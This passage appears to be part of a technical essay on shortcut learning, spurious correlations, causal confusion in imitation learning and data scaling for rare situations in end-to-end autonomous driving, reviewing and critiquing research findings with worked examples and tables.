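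*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) recounts a well-known example from medicine. Networks meant to detect a collapsed lung relied on the presence of a chest drain, a device for treating one, so they did poorly on patients who had not yet been treated. Other shortcuts use image textures, backgrounds or rare words, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes them as still common across machine learning benchmarks.

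### The brake-light rule

Sun and colleagues give the example of a predictor that forecasts braking only once the other car's brake light is on. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 scenes in which the car ahead brakes, and the light is visible in 990 of them. In the other ten, the bulb is broken or a van blocks the view. The rule "predict braking when the light is on" is wrong in those ten scenes, or 1% of the total. A rule based on drivers' reasons for braking, such as stop signs, queues and pedestrians, might be wrong in 50, because some of the reasons are out of view. Assume both rules do equally well when the car ahead doesn't brake.

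The light rule has a fifth of the other rule's error, and it is easier to learn because the model only has to detect a patch of red pixels. But it fails in every braking scene where the light isn't visible. In a region where half the brake lights are broken, its error would be 50%, while the other rule's error would still be about 5%. Even when the light rule is right, its warning comes late, because the light comes on only when the driver starts to brake. A robot moving at 50 km/h travels another 14 metres if the warning comes one second later.

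A network that works from images has enough capacity to represent the light rule, the reason-based rule and many mixtures of the two, whereas a planning-based predictor can't learn the light rule if its features don't include brake lights. The network can even fit the training data without error by combining the light rule with a memorised list of the ten exceptions.

Training then selects among these rules. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on a small random batch of examples. In a batch of 100 braking scenes, about 99 show the light. Once the network predicts braking from the light, those 99 scenes produce almost no error, so only the remaining scene still pushes the weights towards the driver's reasons for braking. Sun and colleagues note that the biases of gradient descent can also help a network avoid accidental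 correlations.

The brake light is only an illustration, since their predictors took positions as input, not lights. They have some indirect evidence of a training bias. Five copies of their LSTM, trained from different random starting points, often made the same wrong forecast. If each copy had learned a random one of the many rules that fit the data well, their forecasts should have differed more. However, the copies also shared the same architecture and data, so the similarity doesn't show that gradient descent was responsible.

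Even a simple model can learn a shortcut on an easy task. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analysed linear classifiers, which only add up weighted features and so can represent far fewer rules than a deep network with the same inputs. On easy tasks, gradient descent still led these classifiers to use features that matched the right answer only during training.

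### When larger models did worse

For the capacity argument, Sun and colleagues cite a study that used photographs rather than traffic. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a model grows beyond the size at which it can fit every training example. In one dataset, CelebA, the task was to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and hair colour was correlated with gender. In the other, Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water. Each dataset has four groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The worst-group error is the error rate on the group a model gets wrong most often.

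Sagawa and colleagues focused on a common correction that gives every group the same total weight, so that large groups don't dominate training. Each example gets a weight of 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training data, so an example from a group that makes up 1% of the data has a weight of 100. They also tried a cruder method, which was to delete examples at random from the larger groups until every group was the size of the smallest.

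For CelebA, they trained a convolutional network and varied its width, the number of filters in each layer, from 1 to 96 times a base unit. The errors on test photographs were:

| Training method | Network | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | widest | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Small groups weighted up | narrowest | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Small groups weighted up | wide | under 11.3% | over 60% |
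| Groups cut to equal size | wide | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The results on Waterbirds were similar. When small groups were given more weight in training, a model with 90 features had the lowest worst-group error, at 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

A narrow network can't memorise many individual photographs. If it relied on gender, it would misclassify most blond men, and the extra weight on that group would make those errors add heavily to the training loss. A wide network can rely on gender and memorise the photographs of blond men. It then makes no training errors, so the extra weight on those photographs has little effect.

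A wide network could also learn what blond hair looks like and memorise the few photographs where the hair colour is hard to see. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training favours the solution with the fewest memorised examples. If they are right, training on the brake-light dataset would favour the light rule, which requires memorising ten exceptions, over the reason-based rule, which requires memorising 50.

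They proved a version of this for a linear model with three kinds of input: a core feature that reflects the right answer, a spurious feature that merely correlates with it, and many noise features that allow the model to memorise individual examples. When several weight vectors w fit all the data, training in this setting leads to the one with the smallest squared length ‖w‖², once a common scale is fixed. Memorising an example takes additional weight. With n training examples, of which n_min go against the correlation, they showed that

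using only the spurious feature: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min/σ²

using only the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n/σ²

Here σ² is the strength of the noise features and the γ's are constants. A model that uses the spurious feature only has to memorise the exceptions, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples, because the core feature is noisy. If exceptions are rare enough, using the spurious feature takes less memorisation. Under strict conditions, including at most one exception in 2,001 examples, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a model without noise features can keep that error rate below a quarter.

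Deleting data helped for the same reason. Suppose an engineer keeps only ten of the 990 scenes with a visible light, along with the ten without one. A model using the light rule still has to memorise ten exceptions. The reason-based rule is wrong in about 5% of scenes, so the model would now have to memorise only about one of the 20. For CelebA, cutting the groups to equal size left 3.4% of the photographs, and larger networks then had lower errors on average and on the worst group.

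In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the worst group only when most examples followed the spurious correlation and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were equal in size or the spurious feature was weak, larger models did better. For forecasting, it matters more that larger models did worse when training gave the small groups extra weight. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size, at over 50% for CelebA and about 44% for Waterbirds.

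Sun and colleagues trained their LSTM without giving extra weight to groups such as stopped vehicles, so the photograph experiments don't suggest that a smaller LSTM would have handled those groups better. Sagawa and colleagues caution that their theory assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the core one. In other tasks, the right rule may be accurate but too complex for training to favour it.

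### When larger models did better

Under ordinary training, larger models often do better on the worst group. Pham and colleagues trained image and language models of many sizes on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When they trained models from scratch, larger ones did no better or worse on the worst group. When they started from pre-trained models, which had already learned from a different dataset, larger ones did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer pre-trained network with a 152-layer one reduced the worst-group error by about 18%.

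A model can improve on its worst group and still rely on the shortcut. *AGRO* (2022) found that on MultiNLI, larger models and better pre-training raised both average and worst-group accuracy, but the gap between them stayed the same. The models had improved at the task in general, but the examples that went against the correlation were still harder than the rest by the same margin.

The broadest evidence that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better on shifted data comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on the two kinds of data. The shifted data included new photographs of the same kinds of object, satellite images from later years and images from wildlife cameras in new places. They stretched the ends of the accuracy scale, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts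 about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line in most tests. For a remade version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models.

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. A model that did better on familiar data therefore also did better on shifted data, although it was still less accurate there than on familiar data. Simpler methods, such as logistic regression and comparison with the nearest training examples, lay on the same line as deep networks, so they were no more robust to the shift.

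The reversal in the roundabout experiments does not fit this pattern, perhaps because Miller and colleagues' models learned mainly from examples, while the planning-based predictor also had built-in facts about roads and drivers.

The line also has exceptions within image recognition. In one test, models had to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This variation remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs. Much of the difference between the hospitals' images came from how they stain and photograph their samples. The relation was also weaker for some artificial changes, such as random noise in the pixels.

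I would therefore expect a larger or better forecaster to help when new scenes differ from familiar ones in many small ways, as at a similar junction in another town. When one strong correlation breaks, a good score on familiar roads is much weaker evidence that the model will do well. Broader pre-training can help in that case, but not reliably. In Miller and colleagues' tests, pre-trained models departed from the usual trend between accuracy on familiar and new data for wildlife-camera images, but followed it for satellite images.

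### When more input makes an imitator worse

Correlations are more dangerous when a network chooses the robot's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks trained to drive by imitating recordings of a person. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but the network with the dashboard in its images learns to brake when the indicator is on. On the road, the indicator stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. It has treated an effect of the driver's action as the cause, an error the paper calls causal misidentification.

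Relying on the dashboard indicator is worse than relying on another car's brake light, because the indicator depends on the network's own actions. That correlation breaks as soon as the network takes over from the human driver. The other car's brake light comes on regardless of what the robot predicts, so its correlation usually still holds on the road.

Covering the dashboard wouldn't solve the problem for a network that receives its own past actions as input, because people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. Suppose a 30-second recording has ten steps per second, and the driver brakes once for three seconds. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong at only two of the 300 steps (0.7%), when braking begins and when it ends. But a car that follows this rule and starts out without braking will never brake. A network can also infer past actions from the car's speed.

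De Haan and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley (MountainCar), a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two versions of the same network on the same demonstrations, but gave one version the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, a small symbol on the screen showed this action. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they performed the tasks themselves, however, the networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In the table-tennis game Pong, the network with the symbol predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but played worse.

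De Haan and colleagues cite a more realistic case, a 2019 experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human actions better than one that didn't. When the networks drove, the one with the history covered only 54% as much distance and needed 2.94 interventions on average, compared with 1.30. It also had more collisions, 6.49 compared with 3.38, but these figures varied too much to be strong evidence on their own. De Haan and colleagues also cite two other driving projects in which adding history made an imitator drive worse. None of the three projects had tested whether causal misidentification was the reason.

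### Finding the real causes

Statistics from the recordings may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action gave 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next one. The two real causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so the misleading input looked more useful than one of them. Given the previous state and action, none of the three inputs added more than 0.03 bits, because the past almost completely determined the present.

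Their remedy is to experiment. They first train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random subset in each training example. They then run the network with different subsets and record the total reward for each attempt. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion subsets, too many to try, so they use regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and they keep the inputs that raise it.

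In MountainCar and Hopper, this method identified the real causes within tens of attempts. In Pong and one other Atari game, it restored the reward to the level of a comparable network that had never seen the symbol, and it helped considerably in the third. Asking the expert instead what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

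The method has two serious drawbacks for a car. The network has to act on what may be the wrong subset of inputs, which would be dangerous outside a simulator. The method also needs inputs separate enough to hide one cause at a time, but a camera image mixes them together. De Haan and colleagues used another network to compress each game image into 30 or 50 numbers, and they acknowledge that they tested the method only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

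*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only the habit of copying the previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of the problem. Because the misleading input is known in advance, the method doesn't have to search for it, and the network can learn from recordings alone. This makes the method more practical for driving, but it wouldn't help with a correlation nobody had thought of.

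### Shortcuts in models with broad training

Later robot models have far more data and still learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied end-to-end models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Three of them had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three went to pick up a can of Coke. Both tasks were in the training data, but in recordings from different laboratories.

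A test on a real robot arm showed the shortcut more directly. Researchers fine-tuned a model called π0 on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they placed the camera at viewpoint A and asked for the second task, the arm performed the first. The model had learned to choose the task based on the viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

Xing and colleagues trace the problem to the way the collection grew. Each laboratory's recordings vary little, and they overlap little with those of other laboratories. Take two equally large sets of recordings that have no viewpoints and no object positions in common, and suppose that viewpoint and position are independent within each set. The strength of the correlation between viewpoint and position, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

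Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and positions within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. If each has eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common positions, C is 12 and the correlation falls to 0.25.

Even at 0.25, the viewpoint still shows with certainty which set a scene belongs to. The number is lower only because each set now contains more variation that can't be predicted from the viewpoint. Overlap is the stronger remedy because if both sets use the same viewpoints equally often, the viewpoint gives no information about the position. In controlled experiments with a simulated arm, Xing and colleagues found evidence that both variety and overlap matter. When collecting new recordings was impractical, adding carefully altered copies of the existing ones also reduced the shortcuts,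 in simulation and on a real arm.

Driving data can have the same problem. If, for example, all the recordings of snow come from one city, a network could learn that city's driving habits as a response to snow. More recordings from the same city would make that rule look more reliable.

Training on varied exceptions can teach a model to avoid shortcuts it hasn't seen before, but it may also make the model less accurate on ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, on examples where an obvious correlation gives the wrong answer. As the share of such examples rose, both models improved on types of misleading correlation that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Both also became less accurate on ordinary images, perhaps because they had learned a new shortcut for the misleading ones. *Rigorous Interpretation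 Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that scaling and simple fine-tuning won't easily remove reliance on spurious features, because training still rewards whatever lowers the average error. It doesn't test this claim. The improvements with larger pre-trained models show that scale can at least reduce the damage.

It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data failed on datasets whose groups were based on a strong spurious correlation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models corrected for shortcuts scored considerably higher on validation data than on test data. In one CelebA experiment, choosing the correction's settings by validation score even led to the wrong settings. The smallest groups had so few examples that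 each one could influence the choice.

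## Why does more data help so slowly with rare situations?

A bigger dataset contains more of every rare case, including the exceptions where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that a network trained in the usual way will still improve very slowly on such cases. They give two reasons. Driving has a great many kinds of rare case, and each comes up very seldom. Common situations also often have several correct answers, but a recording shows only the one the driver chose. Both work at Mobileye, which sells an alternative to purely end-to-end driving systems, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

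### Signal and noise during training

Their example is a small classification problem. Nine in ten training examples are of one common type that has two equally correct labels, each recorded at random half the time. On the road, this might be a traffic island that drivers pass on the left as often as on the right. The remaining tenth are many different rare examples, each with a single correct label. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time.

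Suppose a rare case has probability p. Over T training steps it comes up about pT times, and each time it pushes the network's weights in the same direction. The signal is therefore of order pT.

The common examples push on the same weights. The best possible answer for the traffic island is "left 50%, right 50%", but each recording shows a driver going one way, so training makes a correction even when the network already gives that answer. These corrections have no consistent direction. They add up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with √T. If the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each correction falls along the direction that matters for the rare case, so the noise is of order √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is

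pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the case reliably only if the ratio is at least about 1, so T must be at least of order 1/(d p²).

If d = 1,000 and we ignore constant factors, a case that makes up one in 10,000 examples needs about 100,000 steps, during which it comes up ten times. A case that makes up one in a million needs a billion steps and comes up 1,000 times. The second case is 100 times rarer, so the same number of occurrences would take 100 times as many steps. But noise builds up in the meantime, so the network also needs 100 times as many occurrences, which brings the total to 10,000 times as many steps.

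### From one rare case to the whole tail

To extend this to all rare cases together, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies. The i-th most common case has a probability proportional to i^(−β). With β = 2, the tenth most common case is 100 times rarer than the first. With β = 1.25, it is only 18 times rarer, so the distribution has a heavier tail, meaning that the rarer cases make up more of the total probability.

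Suppose the network has learned every case above the i-th and none of the others. Its remaining error ε is the total probability of the cases it hasn't learned:

ε = Σ pⱼ over all j ≥ i, which is proportional to i^(1−β)

Solving for i gives i ∝ ε^(−1/(β−1)), and the probability of the i-th case is then

pᵢ ∝ i^(−β) ∝ ε^(β/(β−1))

Putting this into T ∼ 1/(d p²), with d fixed, gives

T ∝ ε^(−2β/(β−1)), or equivalently ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

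The error falls as T^(−1/4) when β = 2 and as T^(−0.1) when β = 1.25. For comparison, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the classical rate of T^(−1), at which ten times as much data cuts the error to a tenth.

The same algebra can separate the effects of the tail and the noise. If a single occurrence were enough to learn a case, T would be of order 1/p instead of 1/(d p²), and the exponents would be twice as large. The table shows how much more training data would be needed to reduce the error tenfold.

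| Tail | Heavy tail alone | Heavy tail and noise |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| β = 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

Learning would be slow even if every situation had one correct answer, because many situations are rare. When common situations have more than one correct answer, the amount of data needed is squared.

### Weak points in the argument

In the construction, rare cases have arbitrary labels, so learning one doesn't help with any other. The main reason to expect better results from a real network is that what it learns from some cases can help with others. For example, some of what a driving network learns about recognising pedestrians is also useful for recognising a person lying in the road.

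The noise term is also open to question. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that a network with one hidden layer has weights that solve the problem exactly. In that solution, each hidden unit responds to one group of rare examples and switches off for the common ones. A unit passes no gradient while it is off, so common examples can no longer disturb its weights. The noise therefore matters mainly before the units have specialised. They report no training runs that would show how long that stage lasts.

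In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, the limit comes from the training method. Each rare case has one fixed label, so a lookup table could learn it from a single occurrence. The example therefore doesn't support their description of the limits as information-theoretic, meaning that no learning method could avoid them. Larger batches wouldn't remove the limit, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise in each step but uses up the data faster. They conjecture, but don't derive, that the problem gets worse in deep networks, where noise can compound from layer to layer.

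Finally, they don't measure β for driving. In the table, lowering β from 2 to 1.25 makes the required data a million times larger.

### The exponent from language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite "the Chinchilla law", a formula for how language models improve with scale, as evidence that learning is this slow. They say its data exponent is less than 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error 100-fold, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, takes 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as much data.

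The Chinchilla study gives a different figure. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), the researchers trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because a text can usually continue in more than one way. The exponent of 0.28 describes how the loss above 1.69 shrinks with more data.

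*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the formula fitted them poorly because the original optimiser had stopped too early. The paper's own fit has a data exponent of 0.366, which is even further from 0.1.

An exponent below 0.1 does appear in an earlier study. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found one of about 0.095, using a formula without a floor. The choice of exponent changes the estimate enormously:

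| Source of the exponent | Data exponent | Data needed for a hundredfold lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | 10²¹ times as much |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.285 | 10⁷ times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 3 × 10⁵ times as much |

The floor accounts for much of the difference between the two original studies. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, increasing the data from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens reduces the loss of a very large model from 2.81 to 2.00. A formula without a floor would need an exponent of about 0.07 to describe that change. But the part of the loss above the floor falls from 1.12 to 0.30, which is an exponent of 0.28. An exponent below 0.1 therefore fairly describes how slowly the total loss falls, but it can't be used to extrapolate to errors near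 zero, because the total never gets below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues also note that their curve has to flatten before it reaches zero.

Collecting 10²⁰ times as much data would be impossible, and even collecting 10⁷ times as much would be slow. A company that started with 1,000 hours of driving would need 10 billion hours, which would take a million cars 27 years to collect if each recorded for an hour a day.

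None of these exponents comes from driving, and loss on text is a different measure from collision rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slope can change from one setting to another. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, a hundredfold range, so applying their exponent to a ten-million-fold increase is a long extrapolation even for text.

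The theory fits language better with the corrected exponent than with the one Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite. They describe β = 2 as typical of natural language, which gives an exponent of 0.25, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28. But the correction removes the support for β = 1.25, the value behind Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's most pessimistic figures.

A matching exponent is weak evidence for a mechanism. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls it a popular suggestion that power laws in the data cause power laws in the loss, and questions how well simplified models represent real language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead calculates an exponent from how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with longer context and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The result was consistent with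 the learning curves of small language models trained on Wikipedia text.

### Measured scaling in driving

Driving experiments give a more direct answer, though over a much smaller range of data. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of end-to-end planner in CARLA, a driving simulator. A point-estimate planner outputs one plan directly. Like the LSTM's single bell curve, that plan can fall between two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A diffusion planner starts from random numbers and refines them into a plan over several steps. Different starting numbers can lead to different plans, so this planner can represent both options.

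Both planners were trained on five datasets, each about twice as large as the one before, and then tested in closed loop on 220 short routes, each with one difficult scenario, such as merging into traffic. Both completed more routes with every increase in data. The point-estimate planner did slightly better on the small datasets but improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

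The final system, BevAD, uses the diffusion planner. Adding 8,000 newly generated routes to an existing set raised its success rate from 55.3% to 72.7%. On routes that require the car to give way, success rose from 46.7% to 76.7%. Only the version with more data learned to move over for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.

These results show that a levelling-off can come from the planner's design as well as from the data. But they are not a good test of the signal-to-noise theory, because the network in that theory can already represent two correct answers and the noise arises anyway. The simulated data also had less of both problems the theory describes. Holtz and colleagues sampled the new scenarios uniformly, so types that would be rare on a real road were as common as the others. The demonstrations came from a rule-based driver with privileged input, which probably behaves much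 more consistently than a population of human drivers.

Shrinking the network's internal map had about as large an effect as the extra data. The map is a top-down grid of features that the network builds from its six cameras, and the planner reads it. Holtz and colleagues discarded the grid's outer edges and merged the rest into larger patches, which reduced it from 10,000 cells to 375. On the same training data, a point-estimate planner's success rate rose from 36.4% to 57.4%. They suspect the full grid had let the planner memorise landmarks, another form of shortcut. The planner's open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 m to 1.43 m, so an open-loop test would not have shown most of the improvement.

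Open-loop scores can also make the benefits of more data seem to last longer than they do. Holtz and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Naumann and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, in which open-loop error kept falling as a power law with more data while closed-loop performance levelled off. Both studies used point-estimate planners, so it isn't clear whether a diffusion planner's performance would also have levelled off on their data.

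### Searching the logs for failures

If the signal-to-noise argument is roughly right, engineers can greatly reduce the training needed by making rare cases more common in the training data. Making a case k times as common multiplies the signal by k and leaves the noise almost unchanged, so the number of steps needed falls by a factor of k². In the earlier example, making the one-in-a-million case 100 times as common would reduce the training from a billion steps to 100,000. Engineers need new examples of the rare case rather than repeats of the few recordings they have, because a large network can respond to extra weight on a small group by memorising it, as the photograph experiments of Sagawa and colleagues showed.

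Mobileye looks for them with a tool called Meteor, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe in *Driving The Long Tail*. The idea comes from boosting, an older method that repeatedly retrains a model on the examples it gets wrong. Boosting works badly with driving data because a mislabelled image counts as a failure in every round, so the method puts more and more weight on it. It also can't go beyond the examples in the training set. Mobileye's version, scenario boosting, concentrates on whole types of situation instead:

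min over θ, max over s, of E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

θ stands for the network's weights, s is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider lying in the road", G(s) produces variations of s, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The maximum selects the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then reduces that loss. Averaging over many variations limits the influence of any single bad label.

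Meteor searches an index of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for properties such as rarity and visibility. When the driving system makes a mistake, Meteor proposes a cause. In one example, a pedestrian detector seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs. Meteor searched for clips that matched phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", then tested the detector on them. If the loss on such clips is well above average, they are added to the training data. If there are too few clips, a generative model produces more, for instance by changing the weather or the time of day.

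This is a sensible way to concentrate training, but the evidence is a company's description of its own tool. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't report error rates from before and after its use, or whether performance on common scenes suffered. The method also starts from failures in the training data and keeps only those that Meteor can describe in words, so it may miss problems that nobody has recorded or that don't fit a short description. The pedestrian example concerns perception, where there is usually one right answer. Deciding how to drive around the pedestrian is more ambiguous, and more clips of the scene don't remove that ambiguity.

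Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that extra training tasks can reduce the amount of data needed. A recorded trajectory contains very little information about why the driver chose it. If engineers also train the network to locate pedestrians and other vehicles, it gets far more information from each scene, most of it unambiguous.

### Making existing recordings usable

Many rare events are already on video, but a planner that expects several synchronised cameras can't train on footage from a single dashcam. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fills in the missing views. The system estimates the car's path from the front video, then uses a video-generation model to produce the side and rear views. The model keeps the views consistent by using each camera's direction, the estimated scene depth and the neighbouring views it has already generated.

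They fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, and tested it in closed loop on rare events such as work zones and unusual vehicles. The table gives the overall driving score (higher is better) and the collision rate.

| Fine-tuning data | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| NVIDIA rare events, synthetic side views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
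| NVIDIA rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0.0% |
| NVIDIA and Waymo rare events, synthetic side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |
| NVIDIA and Waymo rare events, real side views | 0.736 | 5.6% |

The synthetic views were nearly as useful as real ones, which suggests that one camera may be enough to turn a rare event into training data.

The benefit of the rare events themselves is less certain. The second row appears to be a model fine-tuned only on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories. If so, ordinary driving accounts for 85% of the improvement in score between the original model and the one trained on synthetic views. Adapting to the test setting may have helped Alpamayo R1 more than examples of rare events did.

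The test was also small. Liu and colleagues simulated 53 events, but the collision rates in the table are consistent with a total of about 18 events across the four categories they report. If so, 11.1% is two collisions and 5.6% is one. A model with no collisions in 18 events could still have a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

Adding Waymo's rare events helped with cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones, but not at complex intersections, where the score of the model with synthetic views fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The model with real views also got worse at intersections, so the synthesis probably isn't the cause. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in content between the two datasets. NVIDIA's data had 671 examples of temporary or poorly marked routes through an intersection and 62 of a person directing traffic, while Waymo's had 52 of the first and none of the second.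 Adding the Waymo data made those situations a smaller share of the training set, although their number had not fallen, and in the signal-to-noise model a smaller share means slower learning.

Consumer dashcams are the most promising source, but Liu and colleagues show only example videos for them, with no driving results. Their method also requires somebody to have filmed the event from the front. Meteor's generated scenes don't require such footage, but the generator must accurately simulate how other road users behave in situations for which it has few recordings.

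## Can end-to-end models also fail in ordinary situations?

Collecting more rare events is the right remedy only if end-to-end models fail mainly on rare events. Sun and colleagues state this assumption when they propose using an end-to-end predictor for common cases and a planning-based one for the rest. They acknowledge that it won't always hold, because an end-to-end model can also get everyday situations wrong and a planning-based predictor may do no better in unusual ones. They keep the assumption because they expect developers to give end-to-end models enough capacity to fit the average case well.

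The LSTM also made some large errors on familiar data. One of the switches they tested used the vehicle's whole future path to identify those errors and replaced the forecasts with the planning model's. This lowered the average error on familiar data by 21%, 11% and 17% in the three experiments. A robot couldn't use this switch because it requires information from the future, but the improvement shows that a noticeable part of the LSTM's error on familiar roads came from cases that the planning model handled better.

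An end-to-end planner has a further way to fail, because its output changes what it sees next.

### Small mistakes that add up

A planner trained by imitation might steer a few centimetres too far to the right on an empty road. The next camera image then comes from slightly to the right of where a human driver would have been. The training data contain fewer images from that position, so the next error is likely to be a little larger, and the car drifts further. This process, called compounding error, can begin on an ordinary road.

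Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad it can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let a drive have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the network makes a mistake in a state the expert would have reached. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

The square comes from adding up the damage. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε. In the worst case the network never recovers, so every step from t to the end costs 1, which makes T − t + 1 in total. Summing over all possible times for the first mistake gives

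Σ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

If the network always got back on track immediately, each mistake would cost a single step and the total would be only εT.

Suppose a model has a 1% error rate and drives for 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps per second. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, it makes 0.01 × 100 = 1 mistake on average. If it doesn't recover, the upper bound on the average is 0.01 × 100² = 100 mistakes. This bound is loose, since 100 steps can't contain more than 100 mistakes. If the chance of a first mistake is 1% at each step and every step after it is also a mistake, the exact average is about 37. The quadratic growth is easier to see over shorter drives, where going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the average, from 0.53 to 1.97.

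Real planners recover from some mistakes, so they fall between the two extremes. In *Driving into the Future*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) tested VAD, an end-to-end planner that works from camera images, by moving the car half a metre sideways in scenes from nuScenes. The share of VAD's planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.22% to 1.59%. When they fine-tuned VAD on displaced views paired with paths that led back to the lane, the share fell to 0.91%.

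Half a metre is a small deviation, and the scenes were otherwise unchanged. However, a video-generation model produced the displaced views, and the comparison doesn't include generated views from the normal position, so flaws in the images may explain some of the increase. A car half a metre off its line is also closer to whatever is on that side, which may explain some of it too.

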